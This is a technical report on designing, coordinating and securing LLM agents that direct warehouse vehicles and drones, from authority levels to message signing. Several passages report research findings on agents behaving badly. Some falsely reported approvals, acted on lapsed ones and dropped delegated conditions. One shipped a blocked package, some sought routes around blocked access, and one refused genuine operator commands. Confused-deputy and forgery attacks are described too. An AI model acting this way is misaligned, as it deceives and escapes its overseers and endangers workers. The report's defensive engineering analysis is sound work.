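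The message describes the aisle at a single moment, but the vehicle needs it to stay empty for the whole crossing. A reservation meets that need better, with conventional software giving the aisle either to people or to a vehicle. A light at each entrance shows staff who has the aisle, and a sensor there withdraws the vehicle's permission if someone walks in anyway. The vehicle's scanner remains as the last defence. The drawbacks are that staff can't use the aisle for 25 minutes a day (100 crossings of 15 seconds) and that some will ignore the light when they are in a hurry.

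The wording of the message could cause the same accident. Someone had asked the inspection agent about a pallet, so "clear" may have meant "no pallet", while the traffic agent took it to mean "no people". The table lists this and other causes, with the evidence an assessor should ask for.

| Cause | Effect | Safeguard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person enters after the photograph | Vehicle 4 drives into an occupied aisle | Reservation, entrance sensors, vehicle scanner | Trials with dummies that appear at different points, including blind corners |
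| "Clear" refers to pallets only | The traffic agent lifts the hold with a person inside | Separate fields for obstacles and people | Trials in which a person stands in an aisle without obstacles |
| The network loses "person in aisle 7" | The traffic agent sends no hold | Reports every second; silence closes the aisle | Measured time from a cut cable to a closed aisle |
| An old "clear" arrives again | The traffic agent lifts the hold too soon | Running number and expiry time | Tests with repeated and delayed messages |
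| Two agents on one model misread the same photograph | The second agent confirms the error | A sensor of a different kind | Errors of the model and the sensor on the same scenes, and how many coincide |

### Four levels of authority

On this analysis, the traffic agent can plan routes but should not decide whether an aisle is free of people. Authority therefore has to be assigned for each action, and a single agent may have different levels of it for different tasks.

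| Level | How it works | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent makes a proposal, and a person decides whether to act on it | Maintenance dates, reports of damaged shelving |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares the action, and a person releases it | Unlocking the high-value store |
| Act within fixed limits | The agent acts alone, inside limits that separate software enforces | Routes through reserved aisles, charging times, ordinary internal doors |
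| Never decide | No output from an agent can change the result | Whether an aisle is free of people, emergency stops, the exit from inside the store, the agents' own limits |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, issued the guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It says that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

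Whether a supervisor can review an action also depends on how often it occurs. If each of the eight vehicles needs a new route every two minutes, a supervisor approving every route would receive 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds, which is too many to examine. The high-value store may open only ten times a day, so the supervisor has time to examine each request. Fixed limits should therefore govern routes, and they must be strict enough to work without supervision.

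Agents can also misuse or misreport approvals. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed agents that acted on lapsed approvals, and one that reported "Approved and filed" although its lead agent found no record of an approval. When agents delegated work, they sometimes dropped conditions such as a price ceiling. In the warehouse, the supervisor might approve "open the store for vehicle 4 until 14:10", and the task agent might pass on only "open the store for vehicle 4". The software that controls the lock should therefore read the supervisor's original approval, including the time limit, and ignore any agent's summary.

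An agent may also use another agent's permissions to get around its own limits. The task agent cannot unlock the store, but it could create a transport job that leads the door agent to unlock it. Security specialists would call the door agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to get around a restriction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an update agent that is asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the person who asked had no right to delete them. The lock software should check who started the request as well as which agent delivered it.

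Limits are of little use if they exist only as messages or instructions. In one software-release task that Shekkizhar and colleagues set up, a security agent flagged a malicious package with "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. Other agents, given goals they could not achieve, looked for ways around their restrictions, for instance by reaching the web through a model provider's services when direct access was blocked. A speed limit for vehicle 4 should therefore be set in its controller, where no agent can change it, rather than in the traffic agent's prompt.

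A rule that lets every agent stop a vehicle and none restart one works for many errors, since a false alarm then causes only a delay. But a compromised inspection agent could halt the whole warehouse, and a vehicle might stop in front of the fire exit. The controller can reduce the second risk by not stopping in marked escape routes and instead driving on to the next permitted stopping place, provided that its scanner shows a free path.

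### How much physical work to leave to agents

Government agencies are more cautious about agents in industry. In December 2025, CISA (the US cyber security agency) and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with bodies from five other countries. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments, because these models can produce plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the sentence doesn't rule out every use of a language model in a factory.

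The agencies describe suitable uses with the Purdue model, which arranges industrial systems in levels from sensors and motors (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). They associate predictive machine-learning models with the lower levels and LLMs with the business levels, where LLMs may work on data exported from the plant. At the level between these, site-wide supervision, AI may give operators recommendations. The agencies also tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure conventional automation or manual control can take over.

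On a strict reading, the warehouse's planning platform could therefore recommend routes but not send them to vehicles. However, the text uses the word "limit" and gives examples for each level, not prohibitions. The examples include small predictive models on local controllers, with tasks such as maintaining a known safe state. The agencies accept some machine learning close to the machinery, and their strongest objection concerns language models.

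The May 2026 guidance is broader. It tells organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. It covers ordinary IT and refers readers to the earlier document for operational technology. It also requires agreement between several agents plus human approval for "high stakes actions", which is hard to reconcile with its advice on low-risk tasks, since an organisation that followed that advice would have no such actions to control.

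The most serious argument for using agents more widely is that refusing to use them also creates hazards. If no drone may inspect the fallen pallet in aisle 7, a worker has to go and look, perhaps under damaged shelving. A fair comparison includes both the agent's errors and the injuries people suffer doing the same job.

Another argument for using an LLM is that, unlike a conventional planner, it can interpret situations its programmers did not foresee. CoMuRoS, the robot-team prototype, has replanned on real hardware after unexpected events. Reid and colleagues agree that agents can cope with more variety, but say that this often makes them less reliable and their actions harder for people to understand.

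Requiring approval also reduces throughput. If a vehicle waits 15 seconds for a supervisor on each two-minute trip, it completes about 11% fewer trips. An operator would need nine vehicles to do the work of eight, and the extra vehicle would add traffic to aisles where people work.

The literature contains many more arguments than measured benefits. The 25% reduction in downtime and 15% cut in maintenance costs in the December guidance are targets in a fictional example of predictive maintenance. Laboratory experiments with robots that replan show that adaptation is possible, but not that it prevents injuries or moves more goods. For multi-agent systems in general, Cemri and colleagues note that gains over a single agent are often minimal, and the seven frameworks they tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The agencies base their warning about safety decisions on a known weakness of LLMs,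 not on a failure rate from industrial use.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because most of the promised benefits come from decisions about tasks. An agent can choose the route, assign the job and send the drone without deciding whether a person is in the way. On the present evidence, operators should follow the December guidance on safety decisions. They lose little by doing so, since a scanner or an entrance sensor detects a person faster and more predictably than a language model does.

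The May rule is harder to apply, because the result depends on whether someone assesses the risk before or after accounting for the safeguards. Directing a 400 kg cart through aisles where people work is a high-risk task if the traffic agent's mistakes can affect how the cart moves. It may be low-risk if the reservation system and the scanner stop the cart whatever the agent does. The operator can rely on the lower rating only if it has tested those safeguards and no agent can disable them. Until then the traffic agent should only advise, and the operator can widen the agent's authority in stages as evidence accumulates.

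Drone 2 is a more difficult case. If a motor fails above a busy aisle, the drone has no safe way to stop, and choosing where to come down means interpreting the scene below. A fixed rule such as "descend at once" could drop it on someone. A language model might choose better, but it may take several seconds, which is too long. The designers can simplify the choice in advance by marking landing areas that staff keep free, restricting flights to routes within reach of one, and having the drone's controller head for the nearest.

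## Choosing who coordinates and where the agents run

Even with limits on each agent's authority, designers still have to decide whose plan the machines follow when several need the same aisle, and which computers the agents run on. Both choices affect how far a failure spreads. A single fault can stop the warehouse if one planner directs all eight vehicles, but vehicles that negotiate with each other may never agree. A planner in a distant data centre also depends on the internet connection.

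### Four ways to share an aisle

Suppose vehicles 2, 4 and 6 all need aisle 9 at about the same time. In *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) compared four ways language models could coordinate the vehicles.

With a central planner, one model receives every vehicle's position and task and gives each vehicle its next move. In peer dialogue, each vehicle has its own model, and the models take turns commenting until one outputs a plan for all the vehicles. In a plan followed by dialogue, a central model drafts the plan and the vehicles' models then discuss it among themselves. A planner with feedback also drafts a plan, but each vehicle's model checks its own part and reports back to the planner, which revises the plan until no objections remain.

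The table shows what can go wrong and how many messages a decision takes. The message counts are based on the assumption that each vehicle sends the centre one report and that, in a dialogue, every participant sends a message to every other participant.

| Arrangement | A vehicle's agent fails | The centre fails | A link fails | Messages, 8 vehicles | Messages, 16 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
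| Central planner | Vehicles have no agents | All planning stops | One vehicle gets no new orders | 16 | 32 |
| Peer dialogue | The dialogue stalls or leaves that vehicle out | There is no centre | Separate groups may make conflicting plans | 56 per round | 240 per round |
| Plan, then dialogue | The dialogue stalls or leaves that vehicle out | Vehicles must start without a draft | Some vehicles discuss an outdated draft | 72 with one round | 272 with one round |
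| Planner with feedback | The planner waits, or goes ahead without that check | All planning stops | One vehicle can neither object nor receive the revision | 24, plus 16 per revision | 48, plus 32 per revision |

Doubling the number of vehicles doubles the message traffic with a central planner but roughly quadruples it in a dialogue among the vehicles, because n vehicles form n(n − 1) sender-receiver pairs. A message broker can handle either load. On Zhan and colleagues' home testbed, sending a message to one agent took 35 milliseconds, and sending it to four in turn took 55. A broadcast on a shared channel took 35 milliseconds regardless of how many agents subscribed.

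The models carry the heavier load. In the dialogue that Chen and colleagues tested, each model receives all the earlier comments, so the models process a total of 28 comments in the first round with eight vehicles and 120 with sixteen.

Peer dialogue has no central point of failure, but it can still be less dependable than a central planner. If a plan needs the consent of eight agents, and each is independently available 99% of the time, all eight are available only 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time, compared with 99% for a single planner with the same availability. Peers gain an advantage only if they can carry on without a missing member, which requires rules for how long to wait and who takes over the work. The robots in *DynaHMRC* bid for leadership and elect a leader to propose how to divide the job, so the role isn't tied to one machine.

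### Robot teams in simulation

Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement 40 times on each of four simulated tasks, with teams of 4 to 32 robots (at most 10 in the warehouse and lifting tasks). The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Task | Central planner | Peer dialogue | Plan, then dialogue | Planner with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing boxes between cells | 75% | 25% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
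| Passing boxes, with possible collisions | 27.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Collecting boxes in a warehouse | 15% | 0% | 5% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 90% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 100% |

In the warehouse task, a run failed if two robots occupied the same spot. The robots' models could detect such a collision in the draft plan and report it, whereas a central planner on its own had no such check. This checking took about five and a half times as many model calls.

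The percentages would probably be different today, because the main model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Dialogues too long for the model's limited memory also counted as failures. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the planner with feedback succeeded in only 10% of warehouse runs, so the model mattered about as much as the arrangement. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, concludes that central planners get sharply worse as teams grow and that pure dialogue often underperforms, but it draws partly on these same experiments.

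For small teams, a central planner may be enough. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes tests with two vehicles in the CARLA driving simulator. Central planning was more efficient, though its advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex. Models that received the map as a list of neighbouring points consistently produced valid routes, while those that received it as coordinates sometimes sent a vehicle off the map. The traffic agent should therefore get a list of which aisles connect.

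A central planner has to collect every robot's observations. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) argues that this scales poorly and leaves the whole team dependent on one model.

### What a 17-fold error figure means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. Every system was allowed the same total amount of reasoning, so each agent in a larger team had less.

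The study's names for the arrangements differ from those used in robotics. A central planner that makes every decision itself would count as a single agent in the study. The "centralized" system has a coordinator that reviews other agents' work over several rounds, so it is closer to a planner with feedback. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Reasoning turns | "Error amplification" | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
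|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents without contact | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer dialogue | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus contact between peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues write that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. The increase in failed tasks is much smaller. The paper reports a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and its average success rates imply almost no increase where agents communicate. In its statistical analysis, error amplification had no significant direct effect on success.

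The averages also hide large differences between tasks. A coordinator improved financial analysis by 80.8%, because its agents could research news, company filings and operations in parallel. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the same arrangement reduced success by 50.3%. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team used its budget for messages about these steps. The most robust finding is that adding agents helped little once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

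The paper also gives a formula for the number of turns T that n agents need:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Five agents would need about 51 turns and ten about 157, so doubling the team roughly triples the work. Kim and colleagues infer from this a limit of three to four agents under a fixed budget, but that is too firm as a general rule. In their own trial with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that text consumption per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although low consumption doesn't guarantee good results.

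None of the 260 combinations controlled a machine, and Kim and colleagues list robotic control as something still to test. Taking four times as many turns mainly makes an office agent more expensive, but on a warehouse floor the delay matters too. If each turn takes two seconds and turns run one after another, a single agent needs about 14 seconds and a coordinated team about 55. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels about 110 m while the team finishes.

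The percentages therefore don't apply to the warehouse, but the point about dividing work probably does. Three drones can inspect three aisles separately. But routes through shared aisles depend on one another, so dividing them between agents creates conflicts the agents must resolve.

### When orders don't arrive

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) tested what happens when the network deteriorates. In their simulation, four robots had 40 seconds to keep intruders out of an area. One team obeyed a central commander, another let each robot choose its own task, and a third shared out tasks by auction. In the auction, a conventional formula scored each task for each robot, and the robot's language model could adjust the scores only by choosing among prepared options. A fixed protocol then resolved conflicts between the bids.

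Intruders got through in 32% of runs against the commander's team, 29% against the independent robots and 15% against the auction team. On a perfect network, two or more independent robots were pursuing the same task in 68% of checks, compared with 0% for the auction team.

With limited radio range, the commander's team failed 18 percentage points more often. Only 61% of the orders that would have changed a robot's task arrived. The auction team did no worse than before, although all its robots were connected in only 14% of communication rounds, because a robot that lost contact could still act on its own scores.

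The pattern of message loss may matter more than the average loss. Scattered losses changed each team's failure rate by at most 2 percentage points. The same average loss in bursts raised the failure rate of the commander's team by 10 points, but with 30 starting positions this could be chance.

Part of the auction team's lead has little to do with the network. The commander's model sent a robot to search for intruders in only 16 of 39,077 assignments. On a perfect network, a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reduced the commander's failures from 15 to 8 in 60 runs. When the researchers let the auction team's cheap models rewrite the scoring formula, intruders got through in 53% of runs instead of 15%. Much of the benefit seems to come from conventional rules that restrict what a language model decides.

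The simulation also paused while the models worked, for a median of 2.0 seconds with the cheap model and 5.7 with the stronger one, whereas real vehicles would have kept moving. Huang, Liu and colleagues showed in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) that no arrangement that puts agents on robots keeps out false claims by itself.

### Three agents in a home

Zhan and colleagues used their home system to examine where agents should run. A Mac mini hosted the message broker and the coordinating agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. An Android phone ran a mobile agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small Intel computer ran an agent that used GPT-5.2, and it passed commands to the home-automation software. The system included five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone.

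The researchers call this system "edge-local", meaning it runs on computers in the home, but they also write that its model requests went to cloud providers. By their own definitions, it was closer to a mixed system, in which local computers operate the devices and the cloud does the heavy reasoning.

This matters for their finding about data. No data left the home during ten minutes with 280 local operations, while ten calls to a cloud model sent about 65 kilobytes. A single decision by one of the cloud models during those ten minutes would have sent data out of the home. The researchers acknowledge that the two workloads didn't match.

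Putting the broker in the building does little for speed unless the model is also fast. If the model takes two seconds to choose a command, the 117 milliseconds for local messaging and switching are only about 6% of the total time.

With its default settings, the broker accepted all four kinds of improper message that the researchers tried: anonymous commands, forged commands, repeated commands, and commands that bypassed the agents' own checks by going straight to a safety channel. Message signing and restrictions on each channel are established remedies, but the researchers tested neither.

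The phone's agent was the one that silently switched to the cloud. Only 109 kilobytes of sensor data was enough to overload its local model, and the request then went to Anthropic's cloud service. The paper lists a cloud model for the phone and doesn't explain how the local model fits with it. An attacker could deliberately overload an agent to send private data out of the building. The operator can block these fallbacks, though an overloaded agent will then stop working, or log each one, which doesn't prevent the data from leaving.

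The same agent was out of contact for 35.7 seconds after losing Wi-Fi. This is a good reason not to put a coordinator on a mobile device, even if a better backup link would shorten the gap.

After the tests with forged messages, the coordinating agent began to treat everything on the message channel as suspect and refused real commands from its operator. The researchers regained control only by confirming their instructions through Telegram, a separate chat service. An attacker could cause the same failure just by sending obvious forgeries, without taking over any agent. Authentication would help the agent tell real commands from false ones, but the agent might still refuse a real one for another reason. A supervisor's stop command should therefore go directly to the vehicles' controllers, so that no language model can refuse it.

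The researchers later added two agents, one of which keeps a shared, versioned record of the system's state. This addresses the earlier problem of agents working from different copies of a task, because an agent can check whether its copy is out of date before acting. This agent has no access to the devices, so an error in the record cannot switch anything by itself, but it may mislead the agents that read the record.

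These findings all come from one home-scale installation with one broker, one private network and default settings. They show what an ordinary set-up can allow, but not how often such failures occur or how a hardened industrial network would perform. Zhan and colleagues also claim that architecture matters more for security than the model or its instructions, but they tested no model-level defence for comparison, so their measurements can't establish this.

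### Cloud, local or mixed

| | Cloud | Local | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection fails | All agents stop | Agents keep working | Only agents that need the cloud stop |
| Data | Leaves the site with each decision | Stays, unless an agent falls back to the cloud | Some leaves |
| Ways in for an attacker | One cloud account may expose the whole system | Each computer, plus the shared broker | Both |
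| Checks and maintenance | One place to enforce rules and keep logs | Small computers may lack the power for full checks, and the operator installs updates | The operator has to manage both |

In a mixed system, a powerful cloud model can advise while local software keeps the machines running. But the system can also have the weaknesses of both approaches if nobody has decided which data may leave the local system and what each agent does when the connection fails.

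### The choice for the warehouse

For eight vehicles in one building, the best starting point is a central planner on site, with the vehicles' existing controllers providing feedback. Conventional software calculates the possible routes, and the traffic agent chooses among them. Each controller accepts its route or rejects it for a listed reason, such as an obstacle or a low battery, and the reservation system decides which vehicle gets an aisle. This keeps some of the checking that helped in the simulated warehouse without giving each vehicle its own language-model agent, although a controller can catch only the problems its engineers anticipated.

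The broker, the reservation system and the models for the traffic and door agents should run on a wired server in the building. The traffic and door agents get no cloud fallback. If a model fails, its agent reports the failure and issues no further commands. A second server can take over, provided the two servers can never issue commands at the same time.

A small model may be good enough for the traffic agent, because it only picks from a list. In the auction experiment, a cheap model restricted to prepared options let intruders through as often as a stronger model with wide authority. This is one simulation result, so the operator would have to test the model on its own routes. The task, inspection and energy agents can use cloud models if the supervisor can assign jobs by hand during an outage and the operator accepts that drone images will leave the building.

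Poor radio coverage would change this choice. If vehicles often lose contact for longer than it takes to cover one stretch of their route, they should carry software that shares out jobs by auction and lets each vehicle continue within its reserved area. The operator should measure the longest gaps in contact as well as the average message loss, since resending a message can make up for scattered losses but not for a long gap.

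Adding vehicles could also overload the planner. Each vehicle needs a new route every two minutes, or 30 an hour. If the model takes 5.7 seconds per route and handles one request at a time, it reaches its limit at 3600 / (30 × 5.7) ≈ 21 vehicles, and sooner if controllers reject many routes. At 2.0 seconds per route, the limit is 60 vehicles. Well before the fleet reaches the limit, the operator should divide the building into zones, each with its own planner, and let the reservation system control crossings between them.

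A local server needs staff to install updates and replace failed hardware. An operator without such staff may be safer with a cloud service, but whenever the internet connection fails, the vehicles would have to finish the stretch they have reserved and then stop.

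## Proving who sent a message

The warehouse's message broker now runs on a server inside the building, but a stranger on the Wi-Fi could still publish "aisle 7 clear" in the inspection agent's name. The broker in Zhan and colleagues' home system accepted such forgeries. Cryptographic authentication, which websites have used for decades, prevents them, but many robots lack it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new database of publicly disclosed flaws, built by a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The database covers known flaws, so it doesn't show what share of robots is vulnerable.

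### A key for every agent and machine

Each agent and device needs its own pair of keys. The private key stays with its owner, and everyone else may know the public key. To sign a message, software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A certificate links a public key to its owner through a statement such as "this public key belongs to vehicle 4", signed by a certificate authority that all the machines trust.

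The warehouse needs 17 identities for its vehicles, drones, agents and supervisor, plus one each for the broker, every door and every sensor. Each of the eight vehicles needs its own key. Sharing one key would be less work, but a signature would then prove only that one of the eight had sent the message, and a thief who took apart one vehicle could impersonate them all. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations share them, never change them or protect them poorly.

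The language model should never have access to a signing key, because a prompt injection could get it to reveal the key. Separate software should sign the agent's messages, ideally with a security chip that can use the key without releasing it. The traffic and door agents share a server, so each also needs its own restricted account. Otherwise an intruder who takes over one agent can sign as both.

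When vehicle 4 connects to the broker, each side has to prove its identity to the other:

1. They exchange certificates, and each checks the certificate authority's signature.
2. Each sends the other a new random number.
3. Each signs the number it received, which proves that it holds the private key.
4. They agree on a temporary secret key for the rest of the session.

The random numbers prevent an attacker from passing the identity check by replaying an earlier exchange. The broker must also prove its identity, because a false broker could otherwise collect the vehicle's reports and send it routes.

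With the temporary key, the two sides can use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that takes far less computing than a signature. However, anyone who can check a MAC can also create one. If the inspection agent shared one secret key with the traffic and door agents, the door agent could forge the inspection agent's messages, and nobody could tell from the log which of them had written a message. MACs are good enough for routine position reports, but approvals and door commands should carry signatures.

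### What the signed message contains

A signed version of the blocked-aisle message needs a few more fields than the home system's messages had. The values here are invented.

| Field | Example | Delivery errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Inspection agent, key 12 | Masquerade, together with the signature |
| Recipient | Traffic agent | Wrong address |
| Session and running number | Session 88, message 4182 | Repetition, incorrect sequence, loss, insertion |
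| Time sent and expiry | 10:00:00, valid for 5 seconds | Unacceptable delay |
| Type and content | Aisle 7; obstacle: yes; people: unknown | None |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Corruption, masquerade |

The signature must cover every other field of the message. If it covered only the content, an attacker could put a new time and number on an old "aisle 7 clear" message and send it again.

The traffic agent's software stores the highest running number from each sender and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. A gap in the numbers reveals a lost message, but only when the next message arrives, so sensors still have to report at regular intervals. If the software restarts and loses the last number, it can still reject old messages by their session number, because a message recorded in session 88 is invalid in session 89.

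The door to the high-value store justifies a stricter method. The lock's software sends a random number and accepts only a signed command that contains it. This stops replays even if the lock has no clock. The method takes two extra messages, which would add about 70 milliseconds at the speeds measured in the home system. The bolt takes far longer than that to move.

### Permissions, expiry and revocation

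Verifying a device's identity is not enough without limits on what the device can do, as Shark's robot vacuums showed. Each vacuum had its own certificate, but according to Modern Robotics & A.I., the permissions attached to it were so broad that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher used this flaw to control a second vacuum that he had bought. On models with a camera, this access included the live video. Shark fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026. DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar flaw.

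Permissions should therefore be set for each topic. The inspection agent may publish aisle reports but not door commands, and only the supervisor's console may publish approvals. Vehicle 4 may read only its own routes. The software must also check permissions on every request. ASD's ACSC warns that if it checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid.

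Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. Suppose each certificate lasts 24 hours and the machines renew theirs every eight. A thief who copies a key loses access within a day, unless the thief can also renew the certificate. However, the machines now depend on the renewal server, and if it fails, the first credentials may expire after 16 hours. One-year certificates could give the operator weeks to repair the server, but they could also leave a stolen key usable for weeks.

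Revocation cancels a certificate before it expires, for example when a drone goes missing. The certificate authority publishes a list of cancelled certificates, and every machine has to receive it. A vehicle that is out of contact will keep accepting the missing drone's certificate until it receives the list or the certificate expires. If machines check certificates only when they connect, the operator must also close any open connections to the drone.

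### ROS 2: six files and two switches

ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Its programs, called nodes, normally exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard. Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* that DDS participants find one another and communicate directly. The lack of a broker removes a point of failure, but it also means each participant has to check for itself who is sending.

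DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard, provides a way to prove who sent a message. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists its five components: authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. The SROS2 tools make them available in ROS 2.

Permissions and identities belong to an enclave, which Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* defines as a process or group of processes with the same identity and access rules. If all of vehicle 4's software runs in one enclave, a flaw in its camera program may let an attacker send motor commands. According to the ROS 2 documentation, each enclave has six files. Three establish its identity: the authority's certificate, its own certificate and its private key. The other three are a second authority's certificate, a signed policy for the whole network and a signed list of what this enclave may do.

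All of this is off by default, even when the files are in place. An engineer has to set one variable to turn security on and a second to enforce it. Without the second, a node with a missing or badly signed file still starts, but with no security. A robot can therefore pass a demonstration while part of its software runs unprotected. With enforcement on, the node refuses to start, which is safer, but a mistake in one file may then leave a vehicle out of service.

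The authority's private key needs even more care than the robots' keys, because anyone who has it can create new identities. ROS 2's design documents tell engineers to remove this key before copying the files to a robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a doctored version of the SROS2 tools stole credentials while creating them. An attacker could then impersonate a node inside a network that appeared secure. Engineers should therefore create keys on a separate computer and check where its software came from.

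DDS Security normally protects data with a key that a publisher shares with its subscribers, so one subscriber could forge the publisher's messages to another. An option called origin authentication prevents this by adding a separate tag for each receiver, which makes messages longer with every subscriber.

### MQTT and the agent protocols

In MQTT, the broker checks clients' identities. The standard has fields for a user name and password but lets the operator decide whether to require them. For mutual authentication, the client and the broker can each present a certificate over an encrypted connection (TLS). A list on the broker then determines who may publish to or read each topic. Defaults vary between products. Since version 2.0, Mosquitto, a popular open-source broker, has by default accepted connections only from the computer it runs on, but one line in its settings allows anonymous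 users again.

TLS separately protects the inspection agent's connection to the broker and the broker's connection to the traffic agent. The traffic agent can confirm that a message came from the real broker, but a standard MQTT message doesn't name its original publisher. Whoever controls the broker can write messages in any agent's name. The traffic agent can detect these forgeries if the inspection agent signs the content of its messages.

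MQTT may also repeat messages when nobody is attacking. One of its delivery modes guarantees that a message arrives at least once, so it may arrive twice. A broker can also store the last message on a topic and pass it to every new subscriber. If the traffic agent restarts at noon, it may receive "aisle 7 clear" from 10:00 with a valid signature. The agent rejects this message because its expiry time has passed.

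Agents increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, to connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced by Google, to connect to one another. These newer protocols rely mainly on ordinary web security. MCP's November 2025 specification makes authorisation optional. A server that uses authorisation over the web requires an access token and must reject tokens issued for a different service. A server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from the computer it runs on.

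A2A version 0.3, from July 2025, requires encrypted connections in production. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and the login methods it accepts, and the card may carry a signature. Neither version requires a signature on every message or a running number to detect replayed messages. Their request numbers only match answers to questions. These protocols are suitable for queries, such as asking a maintenance database when vehicle 4 needs new brakes. A command that moves the vehicle should pass through software that adds the missing fields and checks the sender's permissions.

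### What the checks cost

Security overhead matters most when messages are small and frequent. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* points out that some control messages in four-legged robots are sent 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that DDS Security adds more overhead to each message when the sender also guarantees delivery. Suppose signing and checking take 0.1 milliseconds each. At 1,000 messages a second, they use a fifth of the time available for each message. The same delay would be negligible for a new route sent every two minutes.

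*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares the average delay of ROS 2 messages over a million samples in four set-ups: no security, DDS Security, a virtual private network (VPN), and DDS Security with a VPN. It identifies the last set-up as the most demanding in computing load and potential delay. Because averages hide rare long delays, an operator should also record the delay of the slowest message in a thousand, measured on the weakest processor in the fleet.

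Bundling several reports under one signature can reduce the load. A 20-byte position report with a 64-byte signature takes up 84 bytes, so ten signed separately take up 840 bytes, while ten under one signature take up 264. But if the vehicle makes ten reports a second, the first has to wait 0.9 seconds for the last, and at 2 m/s the vehicle moves 1.8 m in that time, so bundling suits temperature readings better than positions.

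Gambo and colleagues cite a study of healthcare systems which notes that cryptography can significantly increase energy use on small devices. This matters for battery-powered sensors such as the one at the entrance to aisle 7, which reports once a second, or 86,400 times a day. If a signature takes 5 millijoules (an assumed figure), signing uses 432 joules a day and would drain two AA batteries, which hold about 27,000 joules, in two months. If a MAC takes a hundredth of that energy (also an assumption), the batteries would expire from age before the MACs drained them. The sensor should use MACs, or the operator can run a power cable to it.

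### Expired certificates, wrong clocks and unsigned stops

Authentication also creates new ways for a healthy system to stop working. If a technician sets up all eight vehicles on the same afternoon with one-year certificates, all eight will lose contact together a year later. The operator can prevent this common-cause failure by staggering the expiry dates, renewing certificates automatically and raising an alarm well before one expires.

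Clock errors can make genuine messages look invalid or old messages look new. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, if messages are valid for five seconds, a sensor that loses its time signal will, after about three days, send messages that appear to have expired or to come from the future. A device that resets its clock to 1970 when its battery fails will treat every certificate as not yet valid. A longer validity period allows for more drift but lets an attacker delay a message for longer. The time signal needs authentication too, because someone who can set a clock back can make an old message look new.

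Signature methods can also become less secure over time. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the US National Security Agency had warned of "recent discoveries", which AI companies had told it about, that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. Warehouse vehicles may stay in service for a decade or more, so their makers need a way to replace the signature method through a software update.

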